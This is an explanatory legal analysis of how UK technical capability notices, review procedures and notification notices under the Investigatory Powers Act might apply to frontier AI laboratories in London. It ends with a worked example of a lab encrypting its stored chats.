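# UK technical capability notices and frontier AI laboratories in London

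## The Act, its notices and the AI laboratories in London

A technical capability notice is an order from the British Home Secretary that requires a communications company to build and keep the ability to help the state carry out surveillance. The power comes from the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (the Act), which governs when police, intelligence agencies and other public bodies may intercept messages, hack into devices and collect records of who contacted whom. Parliament amended the Act in 2024. A company that receives a notice may not reveal it without permission, and the government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that a particular notice exists. The well-known exception is Apple's notice, which concerned its encrypted cloud storage. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about these powers, publicly confirmed that notice in November 2026.

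There is no public record of a notice to an AI company. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers in London and hold things that a government might want, such as users' conversations, unpublished research and the trained models themselves. A government might also want to use a model on its own terms. At present British officials test frontier models by agreement, through the government's AI Security Institute. It is less clear whether the Act would let a minister compel access, which depends first on the kinds of surveillance that a notice exists to support.

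### Taking data and being able to supply it

Interception means making the content of a communication available to someone other than its sender or intended recipient. Content here means whatever reveals the meaning of the communication. An intelligence agency intercepts emails when it copies them on their way to a suspect's inbox, and also when it copies last month's emails from the provider's servers, because section 4 covers messages "stored in or by the system", whether before or after transmission.

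The government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) describes communications data as the "who", "when", "where" and "how" of a communication. Communications data does not include the content. Police who ask a messaging company which account contacted a missing teenager on Friday night, and from what internet address, are asking for communications data. The name and address that a customer types into an online car hire form have meaning, as content does, but since the 2024 amendments they count as communications data because the customer supplies them to get access to the service.

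Equipment interference is the Act's term for hacking. An officer who secretly installs software on a suspect's laptop and copies the files needs an equipment interference warrant. The term "equipment" is broad, and the code's examples include phones, watches, cars and hard disks. A warrant may authorise officers to obtain communications, technical data about the equipment, and "other information". The last category matters for an AI laboratory because its most valuable files are not communications.

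These powers overlap. For example, investigators can obtain a stored email under an interception warrant, an equipment interference warrant or a court order. Part 6 of the Act adds versions of the powers for bulk collection.

These powers permit officials to obtain data, but do not ensure that the company holding it can supply it. Under the code, for example, a network operator that carries another company's encrypted records has no duty to decrypt them merely because the police hold a communications data authorisation. A technical capability notice requires the company to have the necessary equipment, staff and procedures ready in advance. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain anyone's data, so a company could be under a notice for years without supplying any. A company without a notice can also receive a warrant, and must then do what it reasonably can with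 its existing systems.

The Act provides for four kinds of notice. Their recipients are mostly telecommunications operators, a term that covers anyone who provides a communications service to people in the UK or controls certain communication systems.

| Notice | Where in the Act | What the operator must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | Part 4 | Keep specified communications data for up to 12 months | Keep a log of the internet addresses that customers used |
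| Technical capability | Section 253 | Have the ability to assist with warrants and data authorisations | Maintain a means of copying a named customer's messages |
| National security | Section 252 | Take steps that the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security | Provide facilities to the state in an emergency |
| Notification | Section 258A | Tell the Home Secretary of specified planned changes before making them | Report a plan to encrypt a service |

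Even a retention notice, the only one of the four that concerns particular data, leaves the data with the company until a public authority gets separate permission to see it. No operator has to retain anything under the Act until it receives such a notice. The *Notices regime code of practice* lists the factors officials weigh in choosing recipients, including size and speed of growth. A small operator that expects to expand quickly may get a retention notice in anticipation of future need. A young company with a popular chatbot would fit that description, if it counts as a telecommunications operator.

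### Minister, then judge

The Act requires two decisions for most of the intrusive powers. A Secretary of State must first conclude that the measure is necessary and that the conduct it requires is proportionate to the aim. In practice the Home Secretary decides on notices, while the Foreign Secretary signs many of the warrants for agencies that work overseas. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision before it takes effect. The Commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, testing whether the minister decided lawfully rather than taking the decision afresh. If the Commissioner refuses, the minister can put the case to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners. In urgent cases a warrant can take effect at once, and a Commissioner reviews it within three working days.

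Lawyers call this the double lock, but it does not cover everything. Police requests for communications data normally go to an independent office under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, with no minister involved. When the police want to hack a device, a chief officer issues the warrant instead of a minister, but a Judicial Commissioner must still approve it. The list of approval decisions in section 2 of the Act includes retention notices and notices under sections 252 and 253, but not notification notices, the newest kind.

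The same section requires both the minister and the Commissioner to consider whether less intrusive means would work and how sensitive the information is. They must also have regard to privacy and to "the public interest in the integrity and security of telecommunication systems", so a company can argue that a new capability would weaken its defences against other intruders. None of these considerations is decisive, because the decision-makers may weigh them against national security, the prevention of serious crime or the economic well-being of the country.

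A company usually learns that a notice is coming. Before giving a retention notice, for example, the Home Secretary must take reasonable steps to consult the operator. Under the code, those talks should cover cost, technical feasibility and the design of the system. An operator that still objects after receiving the notice can refer it back for review. The Technical Advisory Board, whose members come from the communications industry and the agencies that use warrants, then reports on feasibility and cost. A Judicial Commissioner reports on proportionality, and the Home Secretary decides again.

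The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which is separate from this process, hears complaints from people and companies who believe the state has used the powers against them unlawfully. It sits partly in closed session, where it can examine secret evidence that the complainant never sees.

### Why a copy of the weights matters

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and the weights then contain whatever the model has learned. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. Copying the file takes very little computing, even though training the model takes an enormous amount.

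Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, a description of its structure and enough specialised chips can run the model. An ordinary user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the developer can log the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. The developer has no such control over someone who holds a copy. That person can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, search it for weaknesses or pass it on to others, and the developer cannot recall it. An order to surrender a model's weights would therefore demand far more than an order to let officials use the model, even if the officials only meant to ask it questions.

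### What the laboratories do in London

Google DeepMind is by far the largest of the three in London. It is a research division of Google that spans several countries, and the British company behind it is DeepMind Technologies Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists an incorporation date in September 2010 and a research and development business code. The company's immediate parent is DeepMind Holdings Limited, also British, and its ultimate owner is Alphabet, Google's American parent.

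DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a business that sells research and development to the rest of Alphabet, for £1,325 million that year. It has no direct employees; other Alphabet companies employ the workforce and charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs. Its own computing equipment had originally cost £709,000 and had been written down to zero. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating over the year, an average of roughly 850 kilowatts. That is typical of offices, whereas a data centre that trains frontier models draws at least a hundred times as much. The balance sheet does not show what the research is worth, because the company writes off research costs as it incurs them. Still, if a minister addressed an order to this company alone, it would reach a business with no direct employees and very little computing equipment.

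The identity of the employees' formal employer matters for the same reason. When two unions sought recognition for DeepMind's UK employees in 2026, they sent their letter to Google UK, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026). This suggests, but does not prove, that Google's British subsidiary employs those staff.

Most public figures for the London staff also come from the union campaign, and they differ slightly. Fortune wrote that recognition would cover around 1,000 people tied to the London office. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report in WIRED, gave the same number but described those people as being in "product-focused roles", which would leave other staff uncounted. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number at 1,200 in December and treated that as the whole office. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at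 DeepMind?* estimates that about a quarter of some 4,000 staff worldwide are in Northern Europe and 56% are in North America. A London total of 1,000 to 1,200 looks reasonable and may be low.

How much authority London retains is less clear. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the London-based co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports engineers' claims that power was moving to California. Google denied this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. The disagreement matters legally because a British office that controls fewer decisions and systems can do less by itself to carry out a British order.

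Google is adding space in Britain. Reuters' *Google names London office 'Platform 37' in a nod to railway neighbour* (2026) reported that Google and DeepMind teams would begin moving into a new King's Cross headquarters in the summer, and *The new Square Mile*, a newsletter article, reports its opening. DeepMind also promised an automated research laboratory in the UK for 2026 as part of a partnership with the government (Fortune, 2025).

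OpenAI's British subsidiary is much smaller but, unlike DeepMind's, has employees of its own. It had an average of 110 in 2025, according to its accounts, which Ingham (2026) examined in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. The subsidiary builds OpenAI's commercial business in the UK and does research and development, which it charges to its parent. The cost of that research rose from £48.2 million to £117.8 million in a year. By April 2026 OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London and had signed a lease in King's Cross with room for 544.

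Few of them were researchers. City AM counted around 30 researchers when OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that handled the lease, listed customer support, policy, marketing and sales, as well as research and engineering, among the teams that would move into the new building.

Anthropic also had about 200 people in London in April 2026, when CoStar News (2026) reported that it had taken 158,000 square feet near Euston. The company said the space had room for around 800 people, and CoStar News estimated that the building could hold considerably more. Researchers make up a larger share of the staff there than at OpenAI. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) cites a company executive who put the number of AI safety researchers in London at about 60. Microsoft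 announced a London hub for its consumer AI division in 2024.

None of these accounts, leases and announcements shows where a laboratory keeps its weights. The nearest thing to evidence is Google DeepMind's recruitment page, which describes models that the company trains on Google's own infrastructure and deploys through "the same global infrastructure". Together with the British company's accounts, this suggests that the weights of Google's models are held in data centres run by other Alphabet companies. There are probably copies in several countries, since every cluster of machines that answers users' requests needs a copy of the weights. It is unclear whether any of those copies is in Britain.

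The staffing figures also do not show who in London could access the weights. Researchers who test a model must be able to run it, but they can do that through an internal service that never exposes the file. Research on a model's inner workings tends to need closer access, and some of Anthropic's 60 safety researchers may well have it, though this is a guess based on the nature of their work. Being able to inspect weights on a company's servers also does not mean being able to take a copy out of the building.

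## What a technical capability notice can require

The Home Secretary can use a technical capability notice only for the purposes that the Act allows, wherever a laboratory keeps its files. Sections 253 to 256 govern how the Home Secretary gives, changes and renews a notice. The obligations in a notice must come from the list in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, and the company must take the steps that the notice specifies for meeting them.

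### The conditions for giving a notice

To give a company a notice under section 253, the Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary to ensure that the company can provide any help that a warrant or authorisation might require. The relevant warrants are for interception, equipment interference and bulk collection, and the relevant authorisations are for obtaining communications data. The Home Secretary must also consider the required conduct proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision.

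This test of necessity is about capability. A national security notice must be necessary in the interests of national security, but section 253 mentions neither national security nor crime. Those aims bear on whether a notice is proportionate, and officials must rely on them later, when they apply for a warrant. The Home Secretary can therefore give a notice without any suspect or investigation in mind. The *Notices regime code of practice* is misleading because its paragraph on changing a notice applies the national security test to both kinds of notice. Under section 256, the capability test still applies when a technical capability notice is changed, and the Act prevails over the code.

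Under the code, notices are likely to go only to companies that must repeatedly act on warrants or authorisations. An AI company that received two warrants a year would be unlikely to get a notice, although section 253 sets no minimum number of warrants.

In 2024 the UK Parliament widened the test, so a notice can now be given to one company to secure another company's capability to act on warrants. For example, a company that runs the servers for someone else's messaging app might have to build part of what the app's owner needs to act on warrants. A notice can also be given to a company that is only proposing to become a telecommunications operator, so it could come before a service has any users.

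The Home Secretary must consult the company before giving it a notice. Officials from the intelligence agencies and from the National Technical Assistance Centre, which advises on interception systems, take part in these talks. Section 255(3) then lists what the Home Secretary must take into account:

- the likely benefits of the notice
- the likely number of users of the service, if known
- the technical feasibility of complying
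- the likely cost of complying
- any other effect on the company

If a notice would require a company to remove encryption, the minister must, under section 255(4), consider in particular the feasibility and cost of doing so. The minister has to weigh these factors, but none of them sets a limit. A minister who considered a very high cost and went ahead anyway would have complied with section 255, though the decision might still fail as disproportionate.

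The Judicial Commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. The Commissioner does not consider feasibility and cost as separate questions, so a company that thinks a demand is technically misguided has to make that case to officials during the consultation or ask for a review afterwards. A Commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons. If the Investigatory Powers Commissioner also refuses, the Home Secretary cannot give the notice and has no further appeal.

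### From the notice to the data

Suppose a messaging company receives a notice in March. The notice must allow a reasonable period for each step, and the periods can differ. Over the summer, the company's engineers build a system that can copy the messages of any one account to an agreed delivery point, but no agency receives any messages during that time. In October, an intelligence agency obtains a warrant against one suspect, with the approval of a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, and serves a copy on the company. The company switches the system on only after this, for that suspect's account.

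The wording of the Regulations supports this account, since nearly half of the obligations begin with "to provide and maintain the capability". After the Tribunal confirmed Apple's notice, a government spokesperson relied on the same distinction, saying that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

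A few obligations take effect without a warrant. A company under a notice may have to tell the Home Office about products it has not released, meet security standards that officials choose, and let officials inspect its interception systems. Officials can learn a good deal about the company this way, although a notice on its own gives the state no user data.

The company must comply with the notice, and the Home Secretary can ask a civil court for an injunction if it does not. An injunction is available against a company abroad for only some notices. The government must pay an "appropriate contribution" towards the costs, which under section 249 can never be nil. The company has to agree the sum with the Home Office before it starts work. Under the code, if the company later expands or changes its network for commercial reasons, it has to meet the capital costs itself.

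A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds a requirement. The Home Secretary can renew it only in its last 30 days, after consulting again, reconsidering the section 255 factors and obtaining a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Adding a requirement also needs a Commissioner's approval, and it extends the whole notice by two years from the original end date. For example, a notice given on 1 March 2027 would lapse at the end of February 2029. If the Home Secretary added a requirement in June 2028, the notice would run until the end of February 2031 without a separate renewal. The Home Secretary must keep every notice under review and, under the code, revoke it once the capability is no longer necessary.

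### The list in the 2018 Regulations

Section 253(5) gives examples of the obligations that regulations may contain, and the words "among other things" allow others. In an individual notice, however, the Home Secretary can impose only obligations already in the Regulations. For telecommunications operators, these are set out in 37 numbered paragraphs across three schedules. To go further, the Home Secretary would have to consult the Technical Advisory Board and the companies likely to be affected, make new regulations, and get both Houses of Parliament to approve them. Any new obligations would also have to be reasonable to impose for the purpose of keeping it practicable for operators to help with warrants and authorisations.

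The list dates from 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. None of its paragraphs mentions AI or is about letting officials use a company's products for the state's own purposes. The *Explanatory Note* to the Regulations says that officials produced no full impact assessment because they expected no significant impact on the private, voluntary or public sectors.

The schedules match the powers that they support, and they differ in how much they demand.

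| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supported | Interception, targeted and bulk | Communications data, targeted and bulk | Equipment interference, targeted and bulk |
| Time to deliver | One working day, unless the notice allows longer | Without undue delay, within a specified or agreed period | A period set in the notice |
| Capacity | Up to 1 in 10,000 UK users at once | No figure | No figure |
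| Installing equipment that the government supplies | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Exemption for services with 10,000 persons or fewer | Yes | No | Yes |

**Interception.** A company must be able to carry out an interception and hand over what it obtains within one working day of receiving the warrant. The Regulations define this as 24 hours, not counting time outside working days. A company served with a warrant at 3 p.m. on a Friday would normally have until 3 p.m. on Monday, assuming that a working day runs from midnight to midnight.

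The company must be able to capture in full everything the warrant covers. Where practicable, it must deliver the material in close to real time and leave out anything the warrant does not cover. The interception system must be at least as reliable as the service it copies from. It must also keep records that let an auditor check that the company intercepted the right communications.

Under paragraph 9 of Schedule 1, the company must be able to simultaneously intercept the communications of a number of people equal to one ten-thousandth of the service's UK users. A service with 20 million UK users would need capacity for 2,000 people at once. The notice can set a smaller number but not a larger one. The company might never have to intercept anywhere near 2,000 people, but the total over a year could also be higher, because the limit applies at any one moment. The number is based only on UK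 users, but the paragraph's wording does not confine the interception to people in the UK.

**Communications data.** The timetable in Schedule 2 is looser. The company must be able to supply the data without undue delay, within a period set by the notice or agreed with the Home Secretary. If there is no such period, the code treats ten working days as timely. Schedule 2 is also the only schedule that can require a company to install and maintain equipment supplied by the government. Its purpose must be to enable the company to obtain or disclose communications data.

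**Equipment interference.** Schedule 3 requires a company to maintain the capability for officials to interfere with equipment to obtain communications, technical data about equipment "or any other information". The company may also have to be able to give officials the data they need to get into a device, which could include the version of the software running on a customer's phone. Whether the equipment could be an AI laboratory's own servers depends on what an equipment interference warrant can authorise.

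**New services.** Under all three schedules, a notice can require a company to report in advance any proposed changes to the services the notice covers, proposed changes to other existing services it describes, and the development of new telecommunications services, even if they are unrelated to those already covered. Under the code, the company should report as early as it practically can, and before launch. The Home Secretary can then consider extending the notice to the new service. The Regulations contain no power to veto a launch.

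This could be among the most demanding obligations on the list for a company that releases new products every few weeks. A chatbot company under a notice might have to describe an unreleased messaging or file-storage feature to the Home Office well before its customers heard of it. The duty applies only if the notice includes it, and it would not extend to a research project that was not a telecommunications service.

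Each schedule also allows a notice to set security standards meant to stop unauthorised people from learning about warrants. Under the code, a company is likely to need locked rooms, audit logs, vetted staff, and a firewall between the systems that hold intercepted material and the rest of the business. The government sponsors the security clearances. A company can propose alternative measures if it can show they protect the systems equally well.

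### Small services

Regulation 4(3) exempts a company if none of its telecommunications services reaches, or is meant to reach, more than 10,000 persons. The exemption covers the interception obligations in Schedule 1 and all of Schedule 3, but not Schedule 2, so a service with 300 users could receive a notice about communications data. An exempt company can still receive a warrant. The Regulations also exclude companies that provide telecommunications services only as part of banking, insurance, investment or other financial services.

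The exemption does not cover a company that intends to grow past the threshold, such as a start-up with 500 users and a business plan built on reaching a million.

Unlike the capacity rule, the threshold is not limited to users in the UK. As worded, it does not exempt a company with 5,000 users in Britain and a million elsewhere. The interception capacity required of that company would work out at half a person, and the Regulations have no rule for rounding.

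The 10,000-person threshold is harder to apply to an AI company that sells access to its model to 3,000 businesses, whose own apps serve millions of people. A business can be a person in law, and the *Explanatory Note* refers to "customers" where the Regulations refer to "persons". This suggests a count of 3,000, which is below the threshold. But the note is not part of the Regulations, and a minister could argue that the company provides its service to the people who use those apps. The question doesn't matter in practice for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which have far more than 10,000 direct users.

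### Whose encryption the company must be able to remove

The Act uses the term "electronic protection" for encryption and other measures that keep data unreadable. All three schedules allow a notice to require a company to be able to remove such protection, where this is reasonably practicable and the protection was "applied by or on behalf of" the company. A notice can instead require the company to let the agency that holds the warrant remove the protection. Martin also reports the spokesperson's assurance that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data. An agency could decrypt material itself without breaking that assurance only if the company first supplied the material and a key or tool to decrypt it.

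Some cases are easy. If a photo storage company encrypts its customers' pictures on its own servers, it has applied the protection. If it pays a contractor to encrypt them, the contractor acts on its behalf, and the code confirms that this is enough. If a customer encrypts a file with separate software before uploading it, the company does not have to be able to break that encryption.

A warrant can go slightly further than a notice. The code gives the example of a company that removes encryption for its own business reasons. A warrant could require that company to supply the readable version, where this is reasonably practicable.

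End-to-end encryption is harder to classify. Only the users hold the keys, so the company that carries or stores the data cannot read it. A messaging app of this kind encrypts each message on the sender's phone. It is natural to regard the company as having applied the protection, because it wrote the app, chose the method of encryption and distributes the updates. The company could reply that the user's phone does the encrypting, with keys the company has never held. The code explains what "on behalf of" means, but not who applies protection when the company's software runs on a customer's device.

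The test therefore does not depend directly on who holds the keys. Some cloud companies, by contrast, encrypt files on their own servers with keys that a business customer supplies and can withdraw. The cloud company has plainly applied the protection, but may be unable to remove it once the customer withdraws the key. Whether a notice can require removal then depends on the words "where reasonably practicable".

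Under the code, what is "reasonably practicable" depends on the circumstances and may differ between companies. A company that keeps the keys on its own servers can usually decrypt a file with little effort. A company without the keys would have to change its service first. It could start keeping a copy of every user's key, alter its app to encrypt a second copy of each message for the company, or stop offering end-to-end encryption. Engineers know how to do all of these things, so a company would struggle to argue that they are impossible. It would have a better argument that they are unreasonable, because they would weaken protection for millions of people who will never be named in a warrant.

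That argument is not decisive under the Act, although the code directs ministers to give particular attention to the security of telecommunication systems when a notice would involve removing encryption.

### Whether a notice can require a redesign

The main dispute is whether the Home Secretary can require a company to rebuild a service to gain access it lacks, or can only require it to keep access it already has.

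One argument for the narrower power rests on the word "removal". A company can remove encryption if it holds the key, but would have to build a different service if it has never held one. Another argument rests on the structure of Schedule 1. Paragraph 2 requires a company to "modify" and "develop" systems, but only as necessary for paragraph 1's basic capability to intercept and disclose. Paragraph 8 covers removing encryption separately, with its own limit of reasonable practicability. A company could argue that Parliament approved a duty to build interception systems and a weaker duty to decrypt where the company already can.

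The text better supports the broader power. Paragraph 8 requires a company to "provide" the capability to remove protection as well as to maintain it, and a company can hardly provide a capability that does not yet exist without building it. Section 255(4) requires the Home Secretary to pay particular attention to the feasibility and cost of removing protection, which would have little purpose if companies only ever had to use keys they already held. The code's stated reason for requiring early warning of new services is that the Home Secretary may want the company to modify an existing capability or provide a new one.

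Under the code, a notice may require a company to maintain the capability to remove encryption when it receives a warrant, but does not require it to remove encryption "per se". The capability must concern the company's own encryption and be reasonably practicable. This passage does not mention end-to-end encryption, and it neither explicitly permits nor rules out a redesign, leaving the matter to be decided case by case.

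The distinction between removing encryption and being able to remove it makes sense for a company that holds the keys. Its customers' files stay encrypted until a warrant arrives, and then the company decrypts one person's files. End-to-end encryption, however, is designed so that the company cannot decrypt its users' data. The company cannot know in advance whose data a future warrant will cover, so it would have to be able to read everyone's. Its users would lose end-to-end encryption as soon as the capability came into service, even if no warrant followed.

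Critics of the power also read it broadly. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties organisation, describes notices as orders that compel companies to change their services, and gives a "backdoor" to encrypted data as an example. The campaign group Privacy International objects in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that a notice can force a company to undermine its own end-to-end encryption, creating weak points that hackers could also exploit. According to the group's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, its claim before the Tribunal disputes the lawfulness, necessity and secrecy of the whole system of notices. Its main complaint is therefore about the system rather than how ministers read the word "removal", and the power could be found unlawful even if the broad reading is correct.

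Apple's notice is the only public evidence of how the Home Office interprets the power. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data. Martin explains that users' own devices generate and store the keys, so Apple cannot read the data even in response to a lawful request. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the Tribunal's judges, summarise press reports that the notice required Apple to be able to maintain access to its users' data in decrypted form. If those reports are right, the Home Secretary interpreted the power as covering encryption whose keys the company does not hold, and a Judicial Commissioner approved the decision.

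The spokesperson's phrase about maintaining an ability fits only some of Apple's customers. Apple holds the keys to most iCloud data for customers who have not turned on Advanced Data Protection, and a notice could require it to keep those keys, but it had no access to maintain for customers who had already turned the feature on. In April 2025, Privacy International described the notice as requiring Apple to "remove or modify" its protections, but the text is still secret, so nobody outside the case can check either description.

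The Tribunal has not decided whether the Home Secretary's view of the power is correct. Carmichael and colleagues report that the claims by Apple and the campaign groups raise issues about the powers in section 253, and that the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

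## How the 2024 amendments let ministers delay changes to a service

A company that objects to a notice can ask the Home Secretary to review it before bringing a claim in the Tribunal. Until 2025, the company could change its service freely during the review. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 now bars changes during the review that would reduce the company's ability to help with surveillance. It also created notification notices, which require a company to tell the Home Secretary about such changes in advance. Both provisions took effect on 20 June 2025.

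### How a review works

Section 257 gives a company the right to a review of a technical capability notice or a national security notice, and section 90 has matching rules for data retention notices. The company can refer the whole notice or only the part it objects to. Under the *Notices regime code of practice*, it can do this when it receives the notice and again if the Home Secretary varies or renews it.

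The Technical Advisory Board considers feasibility and cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. Both must let the company and the Home Secretary give evidence. The Commissioner can now set a deadline for that evidence, and neither the Commissioner nor the Board has to consider late evidence. They report their conclusions to both sides.

The Home Secretary must then revoke, vary or confirm the notice. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must also approve any decision to vary or confirm it. Under section 258, *Approval of notices following review under section 257*, the Commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on both necessity and proportionality. This partly answers a complaint from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Regulations* (2025), that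 the judge in a review considers only proportionality. A judge does consider necessity before a confirmed notice takes effect, but only after the company has given its evidence. A company that loses can still go to the Tribunal, which *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) calls its final recourse.

The original Act set no time limits for the review. *The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices ...) Regulations 2025* introduced them. The whole review must finish within 180 days, counting the day of referral as day one. Within that period, the Home Secretary has 30 days to decide, starting when the later of the two reports arrives.

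The 180-day period can be extended by any amount, and more than once, but only if the Home Secretary, a Judicial Commissioner and the company all agree. In exceptional circumstances, the Home Secretary can extend the 30-day period alone, but not past the end of the 180 days. The code gives a change of Home Secretary and a terrorist incident as examples of such circumstances. The trade association techUK had complained in *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* that the Bill contained no time limit. In evidence to the Commons committee, it asked Parliament to remove or clarify the minister's power to extend a review alone. The Regulations largely met that concern, since a company can now refuse to let a review run beyond 180 days.

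The amended section makes no provision for the Home Secretary missing the deadline. Read literally, the restrictions on the company last until the Home Secretary has reviewed the notice, so a late review would prolong them, and the company would have to go to court to enforce the timetable. The Regulations also set no time limit for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval at the end. Under the code, the company need not comply with the notice until that approval arrives. The restrictions presumably last until then too, because the Act ties their end to the same event as the duty to comply.

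### What a company cannot change during a review

As passed in 2016, section 257 excused a company from complying with the part of a notice it had referred for review, without imposing any conditions. A storage company could have referred a notice one day and introduced end-to-end encryption the next, leaving the Home Secretary to review a notice about data the company could no longer read.

The company still does not have to comply during a review. But under the new section 257(3A), it must not make any change that would have "a negative effect" on its capability to assist with any warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. The Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction to enforce this.

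Tom Tugendhat, then the security minister, described the restriction to a Commons committee in March 2024 as a duty to "maintain the status quo" (*Clause 18*, TheyWorkForYou, 2024). It covers only the services and systems named in the notice, and the company can still change those as long as lawful access is unaffected. The restriction therefore preserves only existing access, so a company that could not read its users' files when the notice arrived would not have to make them readable for the review.

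Within a named service, however, the freeze is broad. It covers any change that would reduce, even slightly, the company's ability to help with any kind of warrant or authorisation. For example, a company that refers a notice about the content of messages would probably breach the freeze if it then started deleting that service's connection logs after 30 days instead of 90, because the police might have asked for the older logs. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the code to limit the freeze to "significant" or "highly critical" effects, but the final code does not.

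Optional features are harder to classify. If a company already offers end-to-end encryption as a setting, each customer who turns it on reduces what the company can supply. Because section 257(3A) forbids changes by the company, and the customer makes this one, the company could reasonably argue that it may leave the setting available. A minister might reply that the company itself encrypts each new account.

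Security fixes have weaker protection than ministers' assurances suggest. Under the code, a review will not prevent "routine security patches", but the Act has no such exception. The 2025 Regulations exempt software fixes only from the duty to notify. In most cases the lack of an exception in the Act will make no difference, because repairing a bug rarely affects a company's ability to answer a warrant. It could matter if investigators used the bug, with the company's help, to get into devices. The code would support the company, but a code cannot contradict the Act, as the Home Office acknowledged in its response to consultation, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2025).

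### Notification notices

The freeze on changes cannot begin until a company has received a notice and referred it for review, so a Home Secretary who learns of a new encryption feature on the day it launches is too late to delay it this way. Notification notices, under sections 258A and 258B, therefore require a company to report specified changes before making them. Technical capability notices can already impose a similar duty, so notification notices are mainly useful for companies that are not under a technical capability notice.

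The power applies only to a company that "provides (or has provided) assistance" with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. The 2024 Act sets no minimum amount of assistance, so a company that once gave the police a customer's account details under an authorisation would qualify. A start-up that has never helped with a request would not, however many users it has. The code describes a smaller group of companies, those that disclose "data of significant operational value" or may be expected to.

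Before giving the notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and must consider the notice necessary and proportionate for maintaining the company's capability to assist. The Home Secretary must take into account the same factors as for a technical capability notice, except technical feasibility, which is presumably left out because the company only has to send information.

The safeguards are also weaker. Neither section requires a Judicial Commissioner's approval, although techUK asked Parliament to add that requirement. The company has no right to a review under section 257. The notice has no expiry date, but the code requires the Home Secretary to revoke it when it is no longer necessary or proportionate. The company can complain to the Tribunal, but may not tell anyone else about the notice without permission.

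A company has to report a change only if the notice specifies it and the change would have a "material effect" on the company's capability to assist. This is a higher threshold than the one for the freeze. The 2025 Regulations list four kinds of change that count when they have such an effect:

- a change to how long the company keeps data
- a change in its ability to lawfully provide communications data
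- a change in its ability to lawfully provide the content of communications
- the closure of a service or system

The list is not exhaustive, and the code adds examples such as new functionality, a change of ownership and moving parts of a network abroad. A confidential annex to each notice lists the services the notice covers. The Regulations exempt companies whose services reach no more than 10,000 persons. They also exempt a change that "fixes a defect in installed software" without changing its intended functionality. Adding encryption does not qualify for that exemption. Under the code, a decision to add encryption to any part of a service "might constitute a relevant change".

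The company must give its warning "a reasonable time" before the change. The Act sets no fixed period, and the Home Office told companies it had kept the phrase broad because they vary so much. In the code's example, a company that cuts its retention of some data from six months to five and one that cuts it to seven days must both report the change, but the second should do so further ahead. The warning also gives investigators time to obtain data before it disappears. When a company plans to close a service, for example, the code envisages officials using further warrants while the service is still running.

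None of this lets the Home Secretary forbid the change. The company needs no consent and can go ahead after a reasonable time even if officials object. In the debate that TheyWorkForYou published as *Clause 21* (2024), Tugendhat said that the notification process gave ministers no ability to "delay, prevent or alter" a launch. He was right about preventing and altering, but less clearly right about delay, because a court could order a company to hold back a change until it had given reasonable warning.

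The Home Secretary has to use one of the other notices to block the change. The Home Office said that this would require a new consultation, and that a notification notice would not by itself speed up the process. A Judicial Commissioner would also have to approve the new notice.

### Example: a laboratory encrypts its stored chats

Imagine an AI laboratory whose chatbot has 12 million users in the UK. It stores their past conversations on its own servers and holds the encryption keys, so it can read them. From 1 June 2027, it plans to keep the keys only on users' devices and will then be unable to read the stored conversations. Assume that the laboratory counts as a telecommunications operator under a definition that Parliament widened in 2024, and that it has been given a notification notice covering chat storage.

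The plan would end the laboratory's ability to provide the content of stored chats, so the laboratory has to report the plan. It does so on 1 February, four months before the change. Under the code, officials have ten working days to ask for more information, and then they assess the effect on investigations. Agencies already interested in particular users could apply for warrants to get those users' chats while the laboratory can still read them.

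If the Home Secretary does nothing more, the laboratory can launch on 1 June without waiting for a reply.

If the Home Secretary wants to keep the access, officials must start consulting the laboratory about a technical capability notice. The Act does not prevent changes to the service during this consultation, so if the talks were still going on in June, the laboratory could launch as planned. The Home Secretary could give it a notice afterwards, but the laboratory could refer that notice for review and keep its chats encrypted in the meantime, because there would be no existing access to preserve.

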